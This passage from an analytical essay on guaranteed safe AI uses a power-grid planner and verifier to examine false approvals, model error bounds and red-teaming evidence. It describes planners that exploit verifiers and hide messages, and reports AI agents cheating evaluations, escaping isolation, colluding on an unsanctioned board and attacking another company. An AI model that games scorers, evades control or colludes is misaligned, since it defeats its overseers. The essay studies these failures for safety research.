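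Another sceptic of the security mindset argued that neural networks are far less fragile than the systems security engineers work on. A network will usually still work if developers double its size or delete some of its connections at random, whereas a rocket might explode if someone doubled its fuel. But tolerating random damage is what Schneier's "Murphy's computer" requires. KataGo was reliable in that way too, but it lost to an opponent trained to beat it.

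A commenter on Arbital separated two worries that people often combine. The first is that developers get what they optimised a system for and are unhappy with it. For example, a planner that minimises predicted cost favours schedules whose cost or safety the model gets wrong. The second is that developers optimise for one thing and get a system that pursues another. The commenter thought it reasonable to assume that a maximiser might maximise very well, but considerably more speculative to assume that any impressive training run might produce a malicious superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had done something similar when it selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who mostly care about other things.

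The first worry alone makes an average error rate unreliable, so Pope's argument doesn't justify the simple (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation. It does give engineers a reason to stop assuming that the planner has an attacker's other traits, such as patience and deception. Tests on simulated weather would then be much more useful, because their results would be worthless if the planner recognised the test and behaved well until it ended.

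### Building a planner that doesn't look for loopholes

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, traces the problem to a common design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the actor aims for a high grade, it benefits from any plan that fools the grader into giving one, so the designers have built an adversary into their own system.

He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. The boy might come to value hard work, or he might come to value his mother's judgement that he is working hard. At first he would behave the same either way. But if he values her judgement, he will learn what sways it as he gets cleverer, and eventually he will do whatever impresses her most, even if it involves no work.

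Suppose two grid planners obtain a map showing that the valley is sheltered. The one that aims to keep lines cool would move the load elsewhere, while the one that aims for approval would use the map to find where the verifier is too lenient.

Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He argues that checking a plan is no longer easier than making one when the maker knows how the checker works and designs the plan to fool it. He expects that replacing grades with a pass mark wouldn't solve the problem, because many bad plans would pass too. He makes an exception for a check that accepts only a short list of approved plans, which a bad plan couldn't fool, but people could have specified those plans themselves.

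This criticism only partly applies to a proof checker, because it isn't a trained grader and cleverness can't make an invalid proof valid. Turner's argument still applies to the world model and the specification, because a valid proof can rest on a false premise in either. His argument also depends on what the actor is trying to achieve. As he says, someone who compares five plans and picks the one that sounds best isn't searching for ways to fool their own judgement. A planner that seeks cheap power and needs approval for its schedule is an intermediate case, because approval isn't its goal but it gains whenever the verifier wrongly permits a cheaper schedule.

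Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* turns a similar argument into a design rule that an advanced AI system and its operators should never come into conflict. Developers who want to keep an AI system off the internet should first ask how to build one that wouldn't go online even if it could, and only then disconnect it as a fallback. Similarly, a nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but nobody runs the station assuming it will. If safety depends on an AI system searching for a way out and failing, people must have anticipated everything the search might consider.

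Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* describes two ways to follow the rule. Developers can align the AI system well enough that they don't mind if its search succeeds, or they can keep it from searching in areas where it isn't that well aligned. Blocking the results of a bad search is only a second line of defence. In guaranteed safe AI, the planner can be a black box with unknown aims, so the verifier becomes the first line of defence.

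Arbital also proposes asking whether an AI system would do harm if it knew everything and could do anything. A planner that minimises cost subject to the verifier's approval fails this test. If it knew every error in the model, it would overload the valley line whenever that saved money.

Grid operators could restrict the search by excluding heavy currents in weather for which they have few records. This would probably help, though a similar restriction in Tian and colleagues' experiments only reduced the losses on one task and made no difference on another. Arbital calls putting the principle into practice a major open problem, partly because a useful search often contains a harmful one. A clever enough AI system looking for any way to fetch coffee would also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee once it's off. A search for cheap schedules likewise includes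 schedules that pass only because the model is wrong.

One of Turner's readers objected that his alternative can also fail, because an AI system trained to value an outcome may come to value something slightly different. Developers have to weigh that risk against the risk that the system fools an evaluator. The objection matters for guaranteed safe AI, which is appealing because nobody has to know what the planner values. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to train the planner on the verifier's approvals, but a weak reason to remove the verifier. Operators could train the planner on measured temperatures and real costs, and keep the verifier as a check.

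### Safety engineering or containment?

In answering critics, Ammann described guaranteed safe AI both as safety engineering for highly capable AI and as a high-security containment solution that lets people get useful work out of a system they don't trust. The approach doesn't try to change the AI system's goals.

Ammann's proposals come from both traditions. She suggests pairing the planner with a simpler backup controller. The verifier then only has to prove that, over at least the next two steps, the grid will stay in a condition from which the backup could restore safety, not that the schedule is safe all day. That leaves a false approval less time to cause lasting harm, although the verifier still uses the world model to decide what the backup can recover from. Ammann also recommends monitoring the running system. The grid needs this because the guarantee covers only the model, though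 one critic said monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

Another proposal is meant for a planner that may have a hidden purpose. If a thousand schedules are acceptable, such a planner could pick one that serves its own aims or encodes a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique as well as correct. The planner could then only submit that solution or decline to answer, which gives it at most one bit of influence. Where uniqueness is impractical, the verifier could limit how much choice the planner has.

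Requiring a unique schedule would work better against a planner's hidden aims than against errors in the world model. For a power grid, the obvious way to do this is to demand the cheapest schedule that passes verification. The planner could then no longer choose among passing schedules, but even a perfectly obedient planner would search hard for model errors that hide a limit.

Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that might manipulate people, copy themselves onto other computers or carry out research on their own, but that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This limit works as a threat model. If a planner knew physics that the engineers didn't, it could propose a plan with effects their model didn't allow, and the model would no longer be a sound over-approximation. The limit also avoids the need for security against a superintelligence. According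 to Arbital, such security is unobtainable, and people would struggle to know if they had it.

The limit on physics doesn't rule out ordinary errors, though. Overheating a power line in a sheltered valley takes only familiar physics and one fact that the model lacks. Ammann partly deals with this by restricting the approach to areas that scientists understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. She excludes chatbots and problems that depend on how particular individuals behave.

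A critic asked how anyone could write a sound over-approximation of human psychology when the systems she has in mind might be able to manipulate people. Leaving human behaviour out of the plans doesn't fully answer this, because operators may still read the planner's output. Restricting that output to one number per power station would leave the planner much less room to persuade them.

### AI systems that cheated their evaluators

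Some who shared Pope's doubts observed that security professionals give credit for finding a weakness only after somebody demonstrates it, and that few of the predicted AI failures had been demonstrated. Two cases in 2026 demonstrated such failures, although both involved automatic scoring rather than a world model.

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbade. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

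| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, but they show how much false approvals can matter when an AI system finds them. The automatic scorer corresponds to the verifier, and a cheat it accepts is a false approval. Accepting the detected cheats made the estimate about 24 times as long. Someone who had measured the scorer's error rate on honest attempts would not have predicted this.

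The result is less informative about how often a grid planner would exploit a world model. METR was mainly testing the AI's capability, not its aims, and it thinks the prompts and task wording can affect how often an AI cheats. In METR's examples, the AI obtained information that the evaluators meant to hide. A planner could exploit the wrong value of h without breaking any rule, departing from its instructions or obtaining hidden information.

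METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of it. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A verifier that examines only the finished plan gets no such warning, because a falsely approved schedule looks like any other approved schedule. This is a reason to monitor the planner's reasoning too, even though guaranteed safe AI allows the planner to be a black box.

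The second case was more serious. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days in total at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. The version of their report that METR (2026) published in August describes roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated but found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat on their tasks, and they then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept the results.

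These agents resembled attackers in that they had the ability and the incentive, and they tried repeatedly. But they apparently rarely tried to hide from people, and at least one recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. They put most of their effort into satisfying the scorer, which fits Turner's account of an actor that pursues a high grade better than it fits an AI that wants to cause harm.

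The incident also shows a weakness in limiting how often a planner can query the verifier. If 1,000 copies of a planner share what they learn, a limit of ten queries each allows 10,000 queries in total. Operators would need to set one combined limit for all the copies and assume that when the verifier refuses one copy, the others learn from it.

The conditions made cheating unusually likely. The tasks were hacking exercises, and by one account of the report, 30 to 40% of the target programs had no solution of the intended kind. A grid planner could face a similar problem on a very hot day, when no safe schedule meets the demand for power. Because there are no safe plans, s is zero in the formula f / (f + s), so every plan that passes is a false approval, however rare such plans are. The planner therefore needs a way to report that it has found no safe schedule, and its training shouldn't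 penalise it for doing so.

The agents also had enough freedom in using computers to attack systems outside their tasks. A planner that can output only power settings has far fewer options, provided its isolation holds. In July the isolation failed. A world model of the grid describes power lines and weather, not the computers that run the verifier. A proof that every line stays below 90 °C therefore doesn't protect against a planner that can reach those computers, and engineers would have to secure them separately.

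## How accurate the model must be

If engineers treat model errors as component failures, the model needs to be usually right in the situations that come up, but if they treat them as vulnerabilities, it needs to be right for every plan the planner could submit. Each requirement has a theorem that limits the chance of harm, and the two limits are very different.

Both theorems measure error by **total variation distance**, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. If the model gives a 3% chance that the valley line exceeds 90 °C in the next hour, and the real chance is 5%, the distance between the predicted and real distributions is at least 0.02. It is larger if their probabilities for some other event differ by more.

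### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the model's prediction for the next step is within distance ε of reality in every state the grid could be in and for every action the control system could take. Then for any plan of n steps,

|P(violation in reality) − P(violation in the model)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε

where a violation means breaking the safety specification at any point in those n steps.

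To see why, we can imagine the model and reality running side by side from the same starting state. Their distributions for the next step overlap in all but ε of the probability, so we can pair their random outcomes so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. As in the earlier calculation, these chances multiply, so the two match throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When they match throughout, either both violate the specification or neither does, so their chances of a violation differ by at most the chance of a mismatch.

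Bian and Abate (*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, 2017) proved this bound for systems that move randomly from state to state, and noted that it extends to systems in which someone chooses actions. No general bound can be tighter, because *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives an example that meets it exactly. In a power grid, the equivalent example would be a line that overheats with probability ε each hour when the model gives overheating zero probability.

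The verifier has to subtract nε from the risk that society accepts. If society accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and ε is 5 × 10⁻⁹, then over the year's 8,760 hours nε is about 0.44 in 10,000, and the verifier must prove that the risk in the model is below 0.56 in 10,000. Once ε exceeds the earlier limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, nε is larger than the accepted risk, and the verifier can't approve even a schedule that is perfectly safe in the model.

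In return, the bound holds however the planner searches, as any per-plan bound does, provided that the state includes whatever the planner knows about the next step. Errors in judging outcomes simply add to the total. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the same bound to AI agents that choose actions by simulating the results, and adds a second term for errors in evaluating those results. An agent that picks the option with the best estimate then falls short of the best option by at most twice the combined error.

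Few models of the physical world could meet this requirement. Bian and Abate describe a guessing game that shows how strict it is. A coin toss decides whether you see a record from reality or from the model, and you guess which it is. If ε is one in a million and the record covers a year of hourly readings, the best possible guesser is right at most 50.4% of the time.

Harmless errors also increase the distance. If the model predicts exactly 80.0 °C and the line is at exactly 80.1 °C, the distance is 1, the largest possible, because the model assigned zero probability to the actual temperature. If both temperatures instead vary randomly around those values with a standard deviation of one degree, the distance falls to about 0.04, but the bound still rises to 62% over 24 hours.

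Bian and Abate avoid some of this by pairing similar states. Two states can form a pair if they have the same labels, such as "below the limit", and lead to other paired states with probabilities that differ by at most ε. A line at 80.0 °C can then match one at 80.1 °C. Bian and Abate also show that under a simpler definition from the literature, the error in the chance of reaching a given state could grow to 1 within two steps, however small ε is.

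Long plans remain a problem because, as *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* points out, the bound on violations quickly approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. This bound is already tight, unlike the standard bounds for predictions of total cost, which *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) found to overstate how errors compound.

### When the error is small on average

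Engineers can't test every state and action, so they usually know only an average error over some test data. Call this average ε̄. The bound then needs an extra factor:

|P(violation in reality) − P(violation in the model)| ≤ c × n × ε̄

Each combination of state and action has a ratio: how often the plan reaches it divided by how often the test data included it. The largest of these ratios is c. If the two frequencies match for every combination, c is 1.

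Suppose the model is completely wrong when still air coincides with a heavy current on the valley line, and perfect otherwise. In the test data, the air is still in 2% of hours and the current is heavy in 1%. These conditions are independent, so they coincide in 0.02% of hours and ε̄ is 0.0002.

| How the planner uses the valley line | c | Limit on the error in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| As in the test data | 1 | 0.02% |
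| Heavy current in every hour | 100 | 2% |
| Heavy current in an hour when it knows the air is still | 5,000 | 100% |

The model and its measured accuracy are the same in all three rows. If the test data had not included still air with a heavy current, ε̄ would have been zero and c infinite, so the bound would have given no protection.

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for costs and showed that their bound is tight and that the factor can be arbitrarily large. They also expected the worst case to occur in practice, because the model may greatly underestimate the cost of situations where data are scarce, which leads the planner to choose them. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, gives the example of a warehouse robot trained mainly in one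 corridor. The robot picks a rarely visited shortcut that its model predicts is safe, because the forklifts there were missing from the model's training data.

Random search fits this framework. If the test data are the planner's own random candidates, picking the best of N makes c at most N, the same factor found earlier for best-of-N selection. This limit on c does not apply to directed search.

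Engineers can reduce c by spreading their tests evenly over all possible situations. Ross and Bagnell say this is often the best choice when all the data must come from one batch, but c can then be as large as the number of combinations of states and actions. For example, a hundred lines with ten possible loads each have 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of loads.

Their solution is to keep collecting data while the planner learns. Half of each new batch comes from a fixed set of exploratory situations and half from running the current plan in the real system. The engineers then refit the model and rerun the planner. This removes the planner's own mismatch from the bound, and it worked on a simulated helicopter learning aerobatics. A real grid would have to run schedules before anyone knew whether the model predicted their effects correctly, so the method suits a line with its own cut-off device better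 than one that relies on the verifier.

A planner can also stay close to the behaviour that produced the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the bound with one term for the model's average error and another for how far the planner departs from that behaviour. Errors in these bounds grow with the square of the planning horizon, so some methods use a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines a less strict mismatch factor by averaging over the models that are plausible given the data instead of taking the worst one. That may suit a planner meant to perform well on average, but the average can hide a plausible model in which the line overheats.

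### Models that allow too much

A model can also support a safety proof without being close to reality. For each state s and action a, a sound over-approximation gives a set M(s, a) of possible behaviours, and has to meet one condition:

the real behaviour is in M(s, a), for every s and a

If the verifier proves that a plan is safe for everything in these sets, the proof also covers reality. There is no nε to subtract, however long the plan is. The model can be as vague as the engineers like, provided its sets include everything that can actually happen. If the line reaches 80.1 °C, a forecast of between 70 °C and 85 °C is sound, but a forecast of exactly 80.0 °C is not.

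Modelers commonly build such sets in two ways. **Nondeterminism** lists the possible outcomes without giving their probabilities, and the verifier checks them all, as in the earlier example of household demand between two bounds. **Imprecise probability** gives a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose weather records show only that the valley's air is still between 1% and 4% of the time, and that a heavy current overheats the line whenever the air is still. The verifier has to use 4%, so it would approve a heavy current if the limit on the probability of overheating were 5%. It would refuse if the limit were 2%, even if the true probability is 1.5%.

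In Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, a world model may return a set of probability distributions for each state and action. They consider a simplified model sound if, whenever the real system can move from one state to another in one step, the model allows a step between its translations of those two states. They ask for such an over-approximation only where it is feasible, so a system could meet their definition without one.

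Whether a model can be accurate enough depends partly on how its uncertainty grows. A power line's earlier temperature has less and less effect over time, so an old error dies away. If the uncertainty starts at zero and each step halves it and then adds 1 °C, it never exceeds 2 °C. In a chaotic system, small differences grow. If each step doubled the uncertainty and then added 1 °C, it would pass 1,000 °C after ten steps, and the model would be sound but too imprecise to be useful.

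A verifier that has to handle arbitrary computer programs must lose some usefulness, because it can block every dangerous program only by also refusing some safe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. It also proves that no finite blacklist can catch all the dangerous ones. This limit matters less for the grid, because a schedule that sets each power station to one of a fixed number of levels is not an arbitrary program. A verifier could in principle check every possible schedule against the model.

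### What a margin costs on the grid

On the grid, engineers can make the heating model an over-approximation by adding a safety margin to every predicted temperature. Suppose the air is at 30 °C and the limit is 90 °C, so the current may heat a line by up to 60 degrees. Heating is proportional to the square of the current. With a margin of m degrees, the verifier allows a predicted rise of only 60 − m, so

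permitted current = √((60 − m) / 60) × the current permitted without a margin

| Margin | Permitted rise in the model | Line capacity lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 58 °C | 2% |
| 12 °C | 48 °C | 11% |
| 30 °C | 30 °C | 29% |
| 45 °C | 15 °C | 50% |
| 60 °C | 0 °C | 100% |

An engineer who thinks in failure rates might choose a margin of 2 °C, if that is the model's typical error. This reduces the line's capacity very little and is enough on most lines. But in the sheltered valley the air removes a fifth less heat than the model assumes, so a predicted rise of 58 °C becomes 58 / 0.8 = 72.5 °C, and the line reaches 102.5 °C.

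An engineer who expects the planner to find the valley has to set a margin that covers the worst error. In the valley, a predicted rise of 48 °C means an actual rise of exactly 60 °C, so a 12 °C margin is just enough. Covering the worst error instead of the typical one reduces capacity by about nine percentage points. That is a large loss for a grid operator, but the planner can still do useful work.

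If the engineers can't put any limit on the error, no margin below 60 °C is safe and the permitted current is zero. The error from wind is limited because even still air carries away some heat, so h has a minimum value. But nothing in the heating model limits how hot the air above a fire under the line can get, so no schedule would pass if the model allowed for fires. In practice the engineers would probably assume that there is no fire, so the proof would hold only while that is true, and they would have the operator cut the current if someone reports one.

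Making the model sound causes much less loss when the engineers know where its errors are. If only one line in a hundred is sheltered and they know which one, they can use a 12 °C margin there and 2 °C elsewhere, which reduces the average loss from 11% to 1.8%. But if they pick the wrong line, the model has false approvals again.

### The dispute over feasibility

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, objects to this approach. He considers it laughable to claim that anyone can build sound over-approximations that aren't vacuous, or verify safety properties that aren't trivial. He also complains that advocates of guaranteed safe AI point to closed, well-understood systems when asked whether it is feasible, but to powerful AI in the open world when asked why it matters, though he admits that these are often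 different advocates. He would like to see a demonstration, and thinks that formal tools could still supplement existing practice.

Ammann had already answered much of this in her reply to critics. She distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 °C can be right without giving the exact temperature. Unlike a deterministic model, it doesn't need complete information about the starting conditions. She adds that engineers can often ignore fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, and the robot could beat most people.

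The robot is a weak example because it shows only that a simplified model can be useful. Ammann herself says that nobody has certified a limit on the model's error. The robot can still be useful if it misjudges a shot and loses a point, but a sound model can't have any errors of that kind.

Her most ambitious example concerns biology. Another critic had argued that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating the entire human body, molecule by molecule. Ammann replied that a guarantee of safety needs much less. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists would compare every protein it codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. Each comparison would cover only a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. If no pair allows entry, the virus can't infect anyone, so scientists don't need to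 model what happens deeper in the body.

Ammann acknowledges that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because many of them use a modified virus that must enter a patient's cells to deliver a gene. To allow some of the useful cases, she proposes a library of antibodies that neutralise each potentially dangerous protein, and a ban on making any sequence for which no antibody works. She concedes that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

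The example shows how an over-approximation can replace an impossible prediction with a simpler question. But the simpler question has to cover every route to harm, and this one may not. Influenza viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface, so a model that included only surface proteins would miss them, though a model of the whole patch of membrane could include the sugar. Surface proteins differ between people, and viruses mutate. A DNA sequence could also code for a toxin that isn't part of a virus. Scientists could widen the model to cover these cases, but each addition would probably make it reject more medicines, and they would have to notice each omission before a planner found it.

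Human behaviour raises similar difficulties. Ammann suggests that models can handle people in large numbers, where individual differences average out. Suppose each of a million households draws either nothing or 2 kilowatts, with equal probability. If they choose independently, total demand is about 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only 1 megawatt. But a heatwave or a televised football match makes many households act together. A model that allows any combination has to cover everything from 0 to 2,000 megawatts. A useful sound model needs a range between these two extremes, and its engineers have to justify a limit on how far people will act together.

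Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore too strong as a general claim. An 11% loss of capacity doesn't make a model vacuous, and the heating of power lines matters to many people. Verified software is another counterexample, within the limits of its hardware model. His complaint about the changing argument is harder to answer. People can write useful over-approximations mostly for systems they already understand, and the worst dangers from powerful AI may come through human psychology, new biology or computers that the model leaves out. When he wrote, someone replied that it was unfair to dismiss an approach whose main paper was less than a year old, but that defence is weaker by late 2026.

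### Taking the worst plausible theory

When engineers can't prove that they have included everything, they can compromise by using a Bayesian model, which spreads probability over many theories. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose using the highest probability of harm that any sufficiently plausible theory gives as an upper bound on the true probability, since no one knows which theory is true.

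Suppose the planner proposes a heavy current for the valley line, and the data leave three theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance that the line overheats |
|---|---|---|
| The valley is open to the wind | 90% | 0.1% |
| The valley is sheltered | 9% | 50% |
| The valley is very sheltered | 1% | 90% |

Averaging over the theories gives a 5.5% chance of overheating. The cautious method lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. With α at 20%, it keeps only the first theory and estimates the risk at 0.1%. Lowering α to 5% keeps the first two and raises the estimate to 50%, and lowering it to 0.5% keeps all three and raises the estimate to 90%.

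The choice of α comes from a theorem. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory, before any data arrive, and let δ be the chance of failure that the engineers will accept. If α is below δ × p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the cautious estimate for any proposed action. This holds because data rarely count heavily against the truth. The probability of the true theory may fall for a while through bad luck, but the chance that it ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, the method keeps the true theory, so the highest estimate among the theories it keeps can't be lower than the true one.

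The theorem doesn't assume that past situations resemble future ones, so it still holds if the planner's behavior changes. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues show that engineers can use a simpler rule, which is to pick the theory with the highest product of its probability and its predicted chance of harm. In the table, this is the sheltered valley, with a risk of 50%. With enough data, the chosen theory's estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

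Both results assume that one of the theories is exactly true and had a prior probability above zero. To choose α, the engineers also need a lower limit on that prior. If that limit is one in 1,000 and they want 99% confidence, α must be below one in 100,000. A pessimistic theory with a probability of only one in 50,000 could then rule out a plan.

If every theory assumes the same h for the whole grid, the correct theory, in which h is different in the valley, has a prior of zero, and no choice of α helps. As data accumulates, the posterior concentrates on the best single value of h, and schedules that overheat the valley line still pass. The list of theories must therefore be complete, just as the sets in an over-approximation must be. The Bayesian version is less restrictive in one respect, because data can rule out a pessimistic theory that would otherwise keep the planner from doing anything.

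Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories, one of which was true, so the main assumption held by design. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns. With a very low α, the system rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but collected little reward. With α near 1, the system rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging over the theories. The theorem requires an α below about one in 20,000 for 95% confidence here, so the guarantee applies only where the system is very cautious.

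The paper's open problems include excessive caution and the difficulty of calculating the probabilities. A real system would have to estimate them with a neural network, which may make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent proposing actions hasn't learned to exploit the estimator. Their theorem protects against a planner that searches among actions, but only if the estimates of harm are right for every action the planner might find. An approximate estimator with a low average error brings back the factor c.

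The data can also mislead the system about harm. While the thermometers work, the theory that a line has overheated and the theory that a thermometer has reported overheating make the same predictions. If a thermometer fails, the evidence favours the second theory, and the system may treat an unreported fire as safe. With a low enough α, the system keeps both theories until the first failure.

Delgrange describes a related method, called safe policy improvement, that doesn't use a prior. It keeps a set of models that fit the data and accepts a new way of acting only if it improves results in all of them. Existing versions need a lot of data and don't scale to complicated settings. Delgrange proposes that a verifier should keep updating its estimates of the model's error as the planner changes, and treat routes with too little data as uncertified. This rule would have stopped the warehouse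 robot from taking the shortcut, but the verifier would need to recognise which routes are unfamiliar.

The most direct successor is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, LawZero. It proposes training an AI system only to estimate how probable statements are, given its data. The training does not reward the system for what happens after people use its answers, so it should have no reason to steer events. Such a predictor could then check the actions of other AI systems and block those that look too harmful. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because a dangerous one would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and few of the predictors that training could produce would do this.

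This argument is mostly about a predictor that becomes an adversary, rather than ordinary model error. The guarantee is relative to what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe given the same prior and data. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for such a reasoner to recognise the relevant hazards. It also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and questions designed to fool the predictor. If no record shows that the valley is sheltered, an honest predictor could approve the heavy current and still meet every condition of the theorem.

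## What counts as evidence that the model is safe to rely on

Suppose the grid's engineers claim that their heating model is good enough for the verifier to rely on. To check this, a safety engineer would ask for records of ordinary operation, while a security engineer would ask who has tried to break the model and failed.

| Evidence | Value to a safety engineer | Value to a security engineer |
|---|---|---|
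| Ten years of schedules with no overheated line | An upper limit on the failure rate, if future schedules resemble past ones | Little, unless someone capable was trying to overheat a line |
| Accurate predictions on representative schedules | An estimate of the average error | Little, because an attacker will choose unrepresentative ones |
| Records of past incidents | Failures to count and causes to remove | A list of methods that the next attacker already knows |
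| A failed attack by skilled people | Little, because they chose unusual schedules | Often the best evidence available, but only as good as the attackers |
| A proof | Removal of a class of design errors | Protection against attacks that don't violate its assumptions |
| Years of public scrutiny | Some reassurance about design errors | Strong evidence, if people had a reason to look |

By the 3/N rule, ten years of hourly schedules without an error would put the error rate below about one in 29,000 hours. But the British bank whose cash cards didn't link the PIN to the account could have had an equally good record until someone used a card-encoding machine to exploit the flaw.

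### Insecurity can be observed, but security cannot

Herley (2016) explained in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that one break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that it is secure, because a break-in could still happen later. Herley had used a password of six lowercase characters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That doesn't refute the claim that the password will be guessed, because the claim has no deadline.

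We can therefore test a claim that a measure is enough, but not a claim that it is necessary. If engineers say that a 12 °C margin is enough to keep the valley line safe, a single overheating would prove them wrong. If they say that the line is unsafe without the margin, we could refute them only with a line that lacks the margin and is known to be secure. Years of safe running without it wouldn't count, since the engineers could reply that nobody had attacked yet.

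Herley was mainly worried about waste. New attacks can justify adding a defence, but no observation can justify removing one, so defences accumulate. His example is the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords would have to memorise the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of π. Safety margins on the grid could accumulate in the same way. If engineers add margins of 12 °C for sheltered valleys, 10 °C for falsified weather readings and 8 °C for ageing cables, every line loses 29% of its capacity, and no period of safe operation will show that any of the margins was unnecessary.

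Comparing systems with and without a defence doesn't settle whether the defence is needed either. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Attackers may be using an easier route for now, or the attack may be too rare to measure. If it affects one user in a million each year, a comparison might have to follow millions of users for several years.

Herley suggests stating the conditions under which a defence should make a visible difference. For example, engineers could replace "the valley line needs a 12 °C margin" with "in still air, this line warms 25% more than the model predicts", which they can check with a thermometer at a moderate current. Margins for physical errors are therefore easier to justify or drop than most security measures. Engineers have no such measurement for the margin against falsified readings, because that margin depends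 on what somebody might decide to do.

A proof doesn't remove the problem, because it starts from assumptions about the attacker. Engineers who wrongly assume that the planner cannot alter weather readings will learn of their mistake from a successful attack, but if they assume that it can and design for that, they will never find out if they were too pessimistic.

Reliability testing has a similar limit, since no number of failure-free hours shows that the failure rate is zero. But "at most one overheated line in ten years" covers a fixed period, so records can count for or against it as long as no attacker changes the pattern of use. Herley still considers probability very useful in practice when attackers have realistic limits on their knowledge, abilities and costs.

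### What a failed attack is worth

A red team is a group that a system's owner asks to attack the system. The red team's failure is evidence of security only to the extent that it would have succeeded against an insecure system. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that the heating model has an exploitable error. If the red team would find such an error 90% of the time, its failure to find one lowers the chance to about 9%. If it would find the error only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

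The engineers can estimate the team's success rate by planting errors, for example by giving 20 lines a wrong value of h and counting how many the team finds. The estimate is probably too high, because the engineers can plant only the kinds of error they can think of.

Data on past break-ins can also help us judge how much it means when a system survives an attack. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an intrusion experiment by Jonsson and Olovsson in which student attackers averaged four hours between breaches. If breaches come at random at that rate, an equally weak system would survive twelve hours of similar effort only about 5% of the time. But this calculation would not apply to attackers with better methods than the students had.

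A planner might be one of those attackers. A red team that tries 10,000 schedules in a month provides weak evidence about a planner that compares a million every hour. The team should also have at least as much information as the planner will, including any maps and old temperature readings.

Public scrutiny lets anyone help red-team a model. In 1998 the American standards agency NIST published 15 candidates for a new encryption standard and invited cryptographers to attack them. One candidate, DFC, came with a proof that it resisted certain kinds of attack under a mathematical model. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with methods outside that model. DFC's designers acknowledged that "provable security is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability" but maintained that it added some protection.

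The winner, now called AES, has no proof of overall strength. People trust it because 25 years of attempts have produced no practical attack on the full cipher. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) treats this as the normal way security claims improve. It compares them to scientific theories and even mathematical theorems, which people refine as they find counterexamples.

A world model of one country's grid is unlikely to get as much attention as AES. Breaking AES would make a cryptographer famous, and anyone can try. Few people have a reason to study how a particular valley cools, and checking the model takes measurements that perhaps only the operator has. The engineers would probably have to pay people to look for errors in the model.

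### Random tests and adversarial search

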